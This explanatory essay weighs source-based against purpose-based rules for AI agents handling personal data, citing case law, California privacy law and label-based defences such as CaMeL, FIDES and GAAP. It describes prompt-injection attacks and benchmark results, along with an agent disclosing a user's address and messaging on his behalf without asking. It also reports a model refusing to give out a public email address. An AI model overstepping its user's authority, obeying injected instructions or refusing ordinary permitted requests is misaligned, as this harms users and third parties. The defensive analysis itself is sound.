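# Should AI agents judge the use of personal data by its source or by its purpose?

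## The two rules and an example to test them on

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, email or a web browser. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after writing an answer, an agent runs in a loop. Its language model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. According to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, such systems tend to be able to take in many kinds of material, plan, act through tools and retain information. People already use them to book meetings, plan travel, enter data and compile research reports.

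Much of that work uses personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person, who is often not the user who set the task. So the agent, or the software around it, needs a way to decide whether it may use a given item. The two main candidates are a source rule and a purpose rule. Under a source rule, the decision depends on where the information came from or how the agent obtained it, such as from a public page or from a mailbox the user had opened to the agent. Under a purpose rule, the decision depends on what the use is for.

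### What an agent does with personal information

With a chatbot, a developer could check for privacy in one place, the final answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work with data, argues that agents have no such single checkpoint, because sensitive material passes through their queries, search results, memory and messages to other agents well before anyone sees an answer. EU law already distinguishes most of these steps. The European Commission's *What constitutes data processing* lists retrieval, combination, disclosure and storage separately in its definition of processing.

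The agent first retrieves information by running a search, opening a file or reading through a mailbox. Nobody can approve each document beforehand, because the model chooses its queries as it goes (*Privacy Conductor* (2026) makes this point about agents in general). A mailbox also holds other people's affairs. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, people who write to someone with a connected agent are unlikely to know that the agent exists. There is therefore a decision to make about what to open at all. The ICO, the UK regulator, tells organisations in *Data protection and privacy risks* not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future.

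The agent then combines what it has found. Aggregation means joining separate facts about a person so that together they reveal more than each does alone. It used to take patience. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from little more than a name and an affiliation and assembles a profile from public traces. It reached over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for under $3. In the paper's example, a student posts a conference acceptance email with the name masked, and elsewhere praises the food near campus in a post that displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers. Combining these facts reveals the student's name, which neither post contained.

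An agent can also infer personal data from a single document. If a blogger complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a model that knows the term can infer that the blogger is very likely in Melbourne. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a lender's agent that infers from a borrower's details that she is a woman in a small town. The paper treats this conclusion as personal data in its own right, and as a flow of information that she didn't start and couldn't have refused. Inferred facts are hard to judge by source because no page or message contains them. One solution is to give an inferred fact the same source as the information the agent inferred it from.

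Disclosure, the step most people picture when they think of privacy, is an information flow in which a sender passes information about someone to a recipient. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports the case of Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a pickup, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account to say he was there. Disclosures can be much less visible. An agent that types a person's name and illness into a search box has disclosed both to the search company, whatever it later tells the user. How much a disclosure gives away also depends on what the recipient already knows, which is why *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for checking an agent's plan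 before the agent acts, records each recipient's prior knowledge.

Finally, the agent may store what it learned. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, as memory accumulates, the data becomes less connected to the reason it was collected. Developers may also want to keep the data. Several companies planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools had accessed. The Data Protection Commission told them that this would break EU data protection law, and they committed not to do it.

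Permission to use personal data at one step does not imply permission at the next. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between access and authorisation. A support agent may need a customer's occupation to route a query to the right team without being authorised to send it to a marketing service. The agent holds the same fact in both cases and obtained it in the same way.

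### The two rules as procedures

Dong and colleagues represent permission as a function, allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*), where *s* is the source, *d* the item of data, *p* the purpose, *r* the destination and *f* the field of the outgoing message that would hold the item. This notation shows exactly where the two rules differ.

In its simplest form, a source rule depends only on *s*. The agent looks up where an item came from or how it got the item, and allows the use if that origin is on a list of acceptable ones. Changing *p* doesn't change the answer, so the agent can work it out once and reuse it.

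A purpose rule takes more inputs than a source rule: the item, the task, the recipient, and the setting the item came from. The agent has to decide whether the task requires the item and whether the use fits what people in the original setting would expect. (Using only the personal information that a task requires is called data minimisation.) If both answers are yes, the agent may use the item, but only for this task and this recipient, and it must repeat the procedure for a new task. The item's source still counts as evidence of what people expected, whereas under a source rule it settles the question. Purpose rules come from purpose limitation and contextual integrity. Purpose limitation is the data protection principle that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information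 is proper when it follows the norms of its setting.

The grading scheme in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of agents that misbehave while trying to help, is an example of a purpose rule. Graders mark an agent down for showing the user scraped details about a third party that the user had not asked for. They treat public contact details shown only to the user as a minor fault, and personal data that the task did not need as a more serious one. So an email address can be a fault in one task and the requested output in another.

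The two rules also get their inputs from different places. An item's source is usually recorded, for example as a web address or a login. The agent learns the purpose from the task framing, which is the account it receives of who is asking, what the task is and why they want it. The person who wants the information very often writes that account. Either rule can become too loose. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the UK regulator's thinking, mentions that organisations may be tempted to define purposes too broadly and to grant unfettered access to data and systems. A purpose wide enough to cover everything would stop a purpose rule from restricting anything, and unlimited access would do the same to a source rule that permits whatever the agent can reach.

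In the keyboard example, Robb had given Muse "always allow" permission over a Marketplace profile that contained his pickup address, so a source rule based on the user's permission would have let the address through. A purpose rule might well have let it through too, because a pickup address is meant to be given to buyers. Robb had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, and neither rule, as defined above, requires this.

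A third kind of rule is based on the type of information. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, is a small model that finds and masks eight categories of text, including private addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. But the category of a piece of text doesn't determine whether an agent may use it for a given task, since a courier needs an address to deliver a package and a marketer doesn't need it.

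### Three meanings of "source"

People who say that an agent should go by the source can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the information is public in the sense that anyone could obtain it without special permission, as with a company's staff page.

Or they may mean that it is lawfully accessible to this user, who has a right to see it and has passed that access on to the agent. Examples include mailboxes, calendars and bank records. As *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out, people give a personal agent these records deliberately, because it cannot do useful work without them. The extent of the access can be disputed. Grantham-Philips describes a columnist who reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission; Meta maintains that the integration is entirely opt-in. Companies that hold the data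 also help determine what counts as accessible. In late November 2026 Google announced new controls on how AI assistants reach Gmail. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the change could make agents harder to build.

The most technical meaning is that the item carries a provenance label, a machine-readable tag that records where it came from and who may receive it. Unlike a rule based on public availability, a rule that uses these labels depends on *r* as well as *s*, so it can give different answers for different recipients.

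The three can easily differ for the same piece of data. A friend's message is accessible to the user without being public. A phone number can be public and still carry a label in a company's database that keeps it from the sales team. Everyday statements tend to mix the meanings. Meta, for example, has said that Muse learns about users "based on public information and from what you've chosen to share", which joins public availability to user access in a single phrase.

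### One person and three tasks

The example is an invented person, Marta, an engineer with no public role. An agent can access four pieces of information about her, none of which is labeled with its source. The property register in her country is open to anyone.

| Information about Marta | Where it is | Publicly available? | Lawfully accessible to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | Property register | Yes | Yes |
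| Work email address | Her employer's web page | Yes | Yes |
| Weekly running route | Her running club's posts | Yes | Yes |
| A message about her surgery | The user's mailbox | No | Yes |

The user gives the agent three separate tasks: invite Marta to give a talk, check that she owns the house she is selling, and list where she will be each morning.

Suppose the agent follows the simplest source rule, that it may use whatever is publicly available. For the invitation it needs her work email address, and for the house it needs the register entry. Both are public, so it goes ahead. It also goes ahead with the list of mornings, combining her home address with the club's route, because both of those are public too. It may not use the message about her surgery in any of the three tasks.

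If the rule instead permits whatever the user can lawfully reach, all four items become available in all three tasks, including the surgery message, which might show which mornings Marta will be in hospital. The table has no column for the task because neither version of the rule depends on it, so someone who plans to wait outside Marta's house gets the same permissions as someone who plans to buy it.

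### Three tests

Which rule is better depends partly on how each performs in a working agent, and there are three things to measure.

A rule is trainable to the degree that a model trained on examples of it gives the answer the rule requires in new kinds of cases. Wrongful uses and wrongful refusals (known as over-refusal) both count as errors. If only wrongful uses counted, a model that refused every request would make no errors. Some benchmarks already account for over-refusal. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) scores the proportion of simulated conversations in which the holder of some information rightly shares or withholds it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that work across several applications, also checks whether the agent included the information it had to share. A model that gives the required answers in new kinds of cases has learned the rule,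 but the rule may still be a bad one.

A rule is auditable to the degree that reviewers given the written rule and the agent's records independently reach the same verdict on whether each use complied. Their agreement depends heavily on what the records contain. Dong and colleagues observe that an auditor who has the prompt, the record of permissions and the exact contents of each tool call can directly see whether the agent copied a forbidden item, but that many applications show the user only a summary of what the agent did.

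A rule is more robust to a false account of the task the more often an agent following it gives the same answer under the false account as under the true one, with everything else held fixed. In Marta's case, a tester would ask the agent to compile the list of her mornings twice, once for a user who gives his real reason and once for the same user posing as her running coach, and count how often the answer changes.

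## The case for judging by source: what is public may be used

The simplest source rule, that anyone may use whatever is publicly available, has the most defenders. Free-speech lawyers, press organisations and companies that trade in data hold versions of it, mostly in the United States, where parts of it have become law. They developed it for newspapers and data brokers, but it applies fairly easily to agents. On this view, an agent that reads an open page does only what any person could do, and people don't have to explain why they read one.

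### Four arguments for the rule

The simplest argument concerns what the use reveals.

1. Anyone could already read the information.
2. Using information invades someone's privacy only if it reveals something that others couldn't already find out.
3. Therefore, using this information doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

A coalition of California business associations argued that a person's privacy interest shrinks when information lawfully becomes public, while the public's interest in using it grows. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to narrow the state's exemption for public information. They added that officials redact sensitive identifiers before they release a record, and that people can limit the audience for what they post. So the associations place the duty to protect privacy on whoever releases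 the information, not on every later reader.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because it equates what anyone could find out with what everyone already knows. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, quoted in the committee's analysis, replies that people rely on being obscure, and that collecting their data and making it easy to find changes how much privacy they have. Aggregation strengthens that reply. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy also doubts that people can limit their audience in practice, because social media controls are seldom clear.

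Another argument is about motives, and it doesn't depend on whether the use does any harm.

1. To apply a purpose rule, an agent has to decide why the user wants the information.
2. The agent can't observe the reason, so it must guess or make the user explain.
3. Nobody should have to satisfy a gatekeeper about their motives before reading what is open to everyone.
4. Therefore, an agent shouldn't apply a purpose rule to public information.

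How persuasive this argument is depends on whether an agent is more like a library catalogue or a private investigator. A catalogue returns results whatever the reader's purpose, and most people would object if they had to give a reason for a search. A private investigator finds and combines information for a client, and can reasonably turn away a client who seems dangerous. An agent that fetches one page is more like the catalogue, but premise 3 is much harder to accept for an agent that spends an hour assembling a file on someone, because that is closer to the investigator's work.

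Defenders of the rule also point to people whose work depends on access.

1. Journalists, researchers and people checking a seller do useful work with public information about others, sometimes against those people's wishes.
2. Many of them can't give a reason at the outset, or would damage their work by giving it.
3. An agent that required a good reason would block much of this work.
4. Therefore, an agent should supply public information without requiring one.

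The press organisation Freedom Forum states in *When Private Information Becomes Public* that someone who gains legal access to an official document can publish what is in it. That would include a reporter who started with only a hunch about an official. The business associations go further and claim that the public has the same right to receive lawfully available information whether it is personal or impersonal.

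Supporters of judging by source fear that AI models will refuse ordinary requests. According to a complaint that circulated online in June 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused to give a user a researcher's email address that was printed in the researcher's own papers. One complaint can't show how often this happens. It isn't really evidence against purpose rules either, since authors normally print an address so that readers can write to them, and an agent that applied a purpose rule well would have given it out. Supporters of source rules worry that models will apply purpose rules badly, and that a user who is refused will have no definite rule to appeal to.

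That leads to the argument from predictability.

1. Whether a page is open to anyone is a fact that two people can check and agree on.
2. Whether a purpose is good enough is a judgment, which varies with the judge and with how well the user explains the task.
3. A rule that depends on checkable facts lets people know the answer in advance and gives every user the same answer.
4. Therefore, a source rule is more predictable than a purpose rule and treats users more equally.

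The point about equality is stronger than it may look. Under a purpose rule, a user who writes fluently and mentions a university will probably get more from an agent than someone who types a bare request, even if both want the same thing for the same reason. Premise 1 is less secure, because data usually has to be more than "open" to count as "public" in law, as the California dispute shows.

### Volokh and Bambauer

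The main theorist on this side is the law professor Eugene Volokh. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, Volokh (2000) describes a right to information privacy as a right to stop other people from speaking about you. To enforce it, the government has to control what people communicate, either by regulating them directly or by letting others sue them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, generally bars both. Volokh therefore concludes that broad information privacy rules are hard to defend under existing free-speech law, and he has doubts about creating new exceptions for them. He does accept privacy by contract, under which a court can enforce a company's promise to keep a customer's details confidential.

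Volokh's argument is mostly about telling people things, but much of what an agent does is searching and collecting. Jane Bambauer, also a law professor, argues in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that the First Amendment protects creating knowledge as well as expressing it, so the government needs to justify restrictions on gathering data in much the same way as restrictions on publishing it.

Both theories concern what a government may forbid. The First Amendment doesn't prevent a private company from training its model to decline a request. Volokh's argument therefore supports a rule for agents only if a refusal by a widely used agent restricts access in roughly the way a legal ban would. That premise seems too strong while the user can still open the page without the agent, but it would become more plausible if people came to do most of their reading through agents.

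### Cox and Florida Star

The US Supreme Court has protected the publication of public facts in some hard cases. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a television station had broadcast the name of a 17-year-old who had been raped and murdered. Its reporter had found the name in the criminal indictment, which was open to public inspection. The Court ruled for the station. It reasoned that a state which puts information in open court records must have decided that this serves the public interest, and that a state worried about privacy should keep it out of those records.

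The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection beyond court records fourteen years later, in *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989). A Florida sheriff's department had left a police report in its pressroom that gave the full name of a woman who had reported a robbery and sexual assault. A trainee reporter copied it, and a local weekly printed the name, against its own policy. Florida law prohibited the mass media from publishing the names of victims of sexual offenses, and a jury awarded the woman $100,000. The Court reversed the award. It relied on a principle from an earlier case that the state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless punishment serves a need of the highest order.

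The Court's reasons closely match the arguments for a source rule. The government can usually protect sensitive information by less drastic means, such as redacting a report before releasing it. Punishing someone for repeating what the government has already made public seldom protects privacy much. And if newspapers could be liable for reprinting an official release, they would have to check every release for material that might be unlawful to print, and would probably censor themselves. The Court also said that a state that punishes truthful speech to protect privacy must apply its prohibition evenhandedly. Florida's ban applied only to mass media, so someone who maliciously told all the victim's neighbours would have broken no law.

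*Florida Star* also contains some of the best evidence against the idea that republishing a public fact reveals nothing new. After the article appeared, a man repeatedly telephoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape the woman again. The woman moved house, sought police protection and needed counselling. Her name had been available to anyone who entered the pressroom, but many more people learned it from the article. The Court didn't dispute the harm, but put the responsibility on the sheriff's department, which had already settled with her for $2,500.

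The legal principle also depends on more than the source. The information must be lawfully obtained, true and about a matter of public significance. The Court counted the report of a violent crime as significant without asking whether the victim's name was. The weekly running route of an engineer with no public role seems unlikely to meet even that generous test. The Court also described its holding as limited and declined to say that the Constitution always protects truthful publication. It criticised the Florida statute for imposing liability automatically, with no inquiry into whether the victim's identity was already widely known or whether a reasonable person would find the disclosure highly offensive. The justices therefore wanted a clear rule for permitting speech and a case-by-case judgment before punishing it, which only partly fits the argument from predictability.

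The New Jersey Supreme Court has since found a need that passes the test. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, it accepted that a public official's exact home address was truthful, lawfully obtained and relevant to a matter of public concern. But it upheld a ban on republishing the address under Daniel's Law, a state statute that protects certain officials and their families so that they can work without fear of reprisal.

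### "Publicly available" in California's privacy act

Legislatures have written the source rule into privacy law as an exemption. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over their personal information, including rights to see it, delete it and stop its sale. None of these rights covers "publicly available" information. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo from the state's privacy agency, lists what the term currently includes:

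- information "lawfully made available from federal, state, or local government records";
- anything for which a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made it available to the general public;
- information from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, "if the consumer has not restricted the information to a specific audience".

The exemption covers sensitive information, such as details of someone's health, but not biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge. That exception matters for companies such as Clearview AI, which built a face-search service from photographs on open websites. The Act separately exempts lawfully obtained, truthful information about matters of public concern, in language that closely follows *Florida Star*. Other states, including Virginia, exclude publicly available information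 in similar terms.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California's 2018 Act originally exempted only government records, and a record lost its exemption if a business used it for a purpose "not compatible with the purpose for which the data is maintained". The legislature deleted this purpose rule in 2019, and in 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that added the other two categories to the exemption.

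The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) would have partly reversed this change by removing the words "reasonable basis to believe" and deleting the category of information that other people pass on. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so the wording above still stands.

The argument over the bill matters for agents because it shows that calling information "public" doesn't settle how it became public. The business associations defended the reasonable-belief test as objective and workable, since a company often can't establish how a piece of information came to be public. Mahoney considered the test subjective, because a business could escape its obligations by asserting a belief. An agent faces the same difficulty as those companies on almost every page it opens. It can check whether the page loads without a password, but it usually can't check whether the person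 described there posted the information or somebody leaked it. The argument from predictability needs facts that can be checked, and whether information was published lawfully often isn't one of them.

Consumer Reports had a more basic complaint: under the category the bill would have deleted, anything a person tells a single company or acquaintance is arguably public unless the person specifically forbids passing it on. That goes far beyond information anyone could already have read, so the first of the four arguments does not support it.

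### Scraping open pages: hiQ v. LinkedIn

The best-known dispute over automated collection of public profiles is between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, an analytics company. hiQ used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles, and sold employers predictions of which employees might leave and summaries of employees' skills. In 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, arguing that further copying would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. hiQ sued and won a court order that kept the profiles open to it while the case continued.

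The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that order twice. In its second decision, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), it reasoned that the Act punishes access "without authorization", and that authorization makes sense only where a system generally requires permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had compared this to a gate that is either up or down. A public web page has no gate, so the Ninth Circuit doubted that anyone could break into one. *Van Buren* had cleared a police sergeant of violating the Act when he searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He already had access to the database, and the Act doesn't cover people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them". This is a sensible rule about hacking, but a rule that ignores motives also allows searches like the sergeant's.

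On privacy, the Ninth Circuit doubted that people who make their profiles public expect them to stay private, especially since LinkedIn warned members not to post anything they wouldn't want to be public. But it saw some merit in the lower court's observation that a public profile doesn't imply consent to every use by every third party. The judges were deciding only whether hiQ had raised serious questions, so none of this was a final ruling.

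hiQ then lost. The trial court withdrew the order in August 2022, as Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* recounts. In October it held that LinkedIn's user agreement enforceably prohibits unauthorised scraping and fake accounts. The parties settled in December, on terms set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not, and had to delete its code and the profile data. It also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the anti-hacking law, based partly on its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that these concessions set no precedent, because they came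 from an agreement between the parties.

The Ninth Circuit's reading of the anti-hacking law survived, but hiQ still lost because of its contract with the site. The case therefore at best partly supports the common claim that it allows anyone to scrape public pages. The result is consistent with Volokh's theory, which allows restrictions that people accept by agreement. For an agent, though, it means that a page anyone can read may still come with terms that restrict what the agent's operator may do with it.

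### How a developer collects public pages

Some AI developers follow a similar rule when they gather training data. Anthropic's notice on personal data and model training describes a crawler that collects pages "freely available to anyone browsing the internet". The crawler skips password-protected pages and doesn't bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to block bots. It also obeys robots.txt, a file where site owners can ask crawlers to stay away. Obeying robots.txt is stricter than only checking whether a page is public, because owners can ask bots not to copy pages that anyone can read.

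In the same notice, Anthropic promises not to use personal data in its training material to contact people or build profiles of them, and not to sell the data. So the company applies a source rule to what it collects and purpose limits to what it does with the data afterwards. The notice also mentions that Claude's constitution, the document of principles on which Anthropic trains the model, includes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may have to weigh when it answers a request. Defenders of a strict source rule would accept the crawler's instructions but object to weighing privacy afresh at each request.

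### Where defenders would draw the line for Marta

Defenders of the rule would gladly let the agent do two of the three tasks from the earlier example, the invitation and the property check. The property check is close to an ideal case for them, because an open register lets buyers find out who owns a house and would be much less useful if each buyer first had to prove an honest interest.

The rule keeps the message about Marta's surgery off limits, but California's definition is less clear on this point. Suppose Marta wrote the message herself and didn't ask the user to keep it private. If he passed it to a business, the business could argue that she had disclosed the information without restricting its audience. She could answer that a message to one person is already restricted to a specific audience, and most defenders of the source rule would presumably agree.

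The difficult task is compiling a list of where Marta will be each morning. A strict defender would let the agent compile it and leave the police to deal with anyone who misuses it. Many would prefer to add a separate rule against harassment, which the free-speech tradition allows. In *The First Amendment and Privacy*, Volokh answers "Pretty rarely" when asked when the law can protect someone's privacy by stopping others from saying things about them. But he treats trespass and surveillance differently, because people often do have rights against those. Waiting outside someone's house is much closer to surveillance than to speech.

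They would want the added rule to be narrow. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Criminalization* describes court orders against "harassment" or "stalking" that often forbid the defendant to post anything about the plaintiff. An agent would make the same mistake if it responded to the list of mornings by refusing every request about Marta, including the invitation.

Under one narrow version, the agent would refuse because of something the user said or did, such as threatening Marta or mentioning that she had told him to stay away. This keeps the presumption in favour of access, but it would not stop a user who wants to follow her and gives no reason for his request. The alternative is to prohibit a type of output, such as a schedule of a private person's movements, whoever requests it. Daniel's Law works in roughly this way for officials' home addresses. Such a rule would stop the user who gives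 no reason, without requiring the agent to guess his motives. It would also turn away a friend who wanted to join Marta on a run, and the agent's decision would depend on what it produces as well as on where the facts came from.

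## Source labels that software can enforce

Security engineers have a more exact version of the source rule that relies on provenance labels, which record where data came from. A policy monitor, which is software outside the model, reads the labels and checks each action against written rules before the action takes effect. The general technique is called information flow control, and Dorothy Denning published its mathematics in 1976, long before AI agents.

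Keeping the decision outside the model is attractive because models sometimes misjudge where a piece of text came from, and a cleverly worded message can persuade them to break a rule. A monitor applies the same rule to the same labels, however the message is worded.

### From label to decision

The procedure has three steps.

1. Data enters with a label that names its origin and the people who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, for example, infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients.
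2. When the agent makes something new out of several items, the software gives the result the most restrictive combination of their labels.
3. Before the agent sends a message, the monitor checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. If one isn't, it blocks the message or asks the user.

The second step has a simple formula. Write *R*(*x*) for the set of people who may read *x*. If the agent makes *z* out of *x* and *y*, then

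*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

Someone may read the result only if they may read every part of it. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a text that draws on both may go only to B and C. The monitor lets the agent send *z* to recipients *S* only if *S* ⊆ *R*(*z*), meaning that everyone in *S* may read *z*.

Suppose the message about Marta's surgery has the label {user}, and her public work email address has the label *E*, for everyone. The agent drafts an invitation that includes the address and a line hoping she is recovering well. The formula gives {user} ∩ *E* = {user}, so the draft may go only to the user. The monitor would stop the agent from copying it to the other speakers, which is what most people would want. It would also stop the agent from sending it to Marta, even though she wrote the message about the surgery. Costa and colleagues' way of labelling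 email avoids this problem because it counts the sender as a reader.

This already improves on the two simple source rules, which could only ban the surgery message from every task or allow it in every task.

### Public facts stay public

The same formula has a serious limit. Marta's home address and her running route are both public, so each has the label *E*. A list of where she will be each morning combines the two, and because *E* ∩ *E* = *E*, the formula allows the list to go to anyone.

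| Text the agent writes | What it draws on | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to give a talk | Work email address | Anyone |
| Invitation that mentions the surgery | Work email address, surgery message | The user |
| List of Marta's mornings | Home address, running route | Anyone |
| The same list with her days in hospital | Home address, running route, surgery message | The user |

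Adding more public facts doesn't change the result, since *E* intersected with itself is still *E*. The same problem arises with any other set, so a sales team that may read each of a hundred messages may also read a profile compiled from them. The formula has no term for what the facts reveal together.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a working command line for agents with built-in label checks. Its example configuration labels every web response as public, and in the paper's tests public data could go to any destination.

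A designer could try to fix this with richer labels. Flowsh accepts any set of labels that has a rule for combining them and a most restrictive label, so the designer could tag the address "home" and the route "routine" and block any text that carries both tags. That would catch Marta's list, but it would also stop the agent from telling a friend which bus goes from Marta's house to Saturday's run. Somebody would have to think of each dangerous pair in advance, which seems hopeless against an agent that profiles people from scattered public traces. Such a rule also depends more on the type of information than on its source.

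A second gap may matter more for someone in Marta's position. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check labels only before the agent calls a tool. The man who wants to wait outside Marta's house can read the list on his own screen, so the system never checks its labels. A stricter monitor could check replies too, but he is allowed to read all four items, so even the version with her days in hospital would pass. Because these systems trust the user by design, they protect his mailbox from outsiders but do very little to protect Marta from him.

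### CaMeL and FIDES

Most of these systems guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

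To deal with this, the labels have a second part. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases the two parts as the questions "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" The answer to the second is usually just "trusted" or "untrusted", and labels are combined as cautiously as before, so anything the agent makes partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted.

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, one of the best-known of these systems, in 2025. It divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a separate interpreter then runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that returns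 "allow" or "deny". A malicious email can still corrupt a value, such as a summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. The drawback is that the agent has to commit to its plan before it has read any emails or web pages.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than anything the planning model has seen so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated second model a question about it. It can also read the contents, but everything it does afterwards inherits the stricter label. FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room to hide an instruction.

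Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software, and 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by prompt injection. On GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent with no label checks, 21 against FIDES without the checks, and none against FIDES with them. Hiding text from the model therefore wasn't enough, and the monitor stopped the remaining injections. CaMeL also eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's injections, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

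The zero is impressive but narrower than it looks. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks uses. Nobody who deploys an agent has a list of the fields attackers will use. The test also mainly measures hijacking, and FIDES hid data in it only because of the trust labels, never because of the reader labels. The result is good evidence that labels protect against attackers, but much weaker evidence that they stop an agent from mishandling personal information when there is no attacker.

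FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about what it read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any outside action once the agent had opened something private.

### An environment that asks the user

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on personal information in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. They designed their system, GAAP, on the assumption that the model may be wrong or compromised, and that even the user's prompt may contain an attack.

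GAAP keeps items such as a passport number in its own store, each under a name. The agent writes a plan that refers to the items by name, and GAAP fills in the values as it runs the plan. The model receives a value only if the user allows it, because GAAP treats the company that runs the model as an outside party. The name also serves as the label, which carries over to anything the agent makes from the value.

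Before each tool call, GAAP works out which items would reach which outside party and looks up each pair in a table of permissions. If a pair has no entry, GAAP stops, asks the user (for instance, whether a named file may go to a named email address), and saves the answer. The table starts empty, so nobody has to write a policy in advance.

GAAP keeps a log of past disclosures so that it can track information that a recipient later sends back. Suppose an agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the next day the user asks it to email the airline's confirmation, which may well contain the number, to a friend. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in the log, labels the confirmation accordingly and asks the user before sending it.

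Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none of them got private data out of GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an agent with no defences. Five succeeded against an agent that needed a second model's approval for every tool call, and five succeeded against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a policy for each task.

GAAP would handle Marta's list differently than Flowsh would. It treats anything a tool returns as possibly private, even a page from an open register, unless someone has specified otherwise. If the user asked the agent to send the list to a friend, GAAP would probably stop and ask for approval, but it would ask the user, who wants the list sent, and Marta has no entry in the table and no way to add one.

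### Tasks lost and questions asked

Label checks stop some legitimate work. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 59% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 52.5% of its banking tasks, while an agent without checks completed 75% and 98.8%. Most of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Stronger models lose fewer tasks to the checks. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, the share of travel tasks FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%.

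Sources disagree on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it as comparable to an undefended agent on AgentDojo, while Stanley and colleagues found it clearly behind. They also cite a score of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers as it works. A plan fixed at the start would probably fail on such tasks.

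In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues put the loss for such systems at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because many commercial agents ask a person to approve any action with real consequences. An agent that completes 75% of its tasks with unlimited approvals still relies on that person. When the researchers counted only the tasks an agent finished without approvals, the order reversed. With o3-mini as the model, the basic agent finished 24%, FIDES 50%, and their own system, which tells the planning model the rules in advance, 59%.

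The most recent figures come from the Flowsh tests, in which GPT-6.2 Sol did office and research tasks. Kim and colleagues assumed a very strong attacker who takes full control of the model as soon as it reads malicious text.

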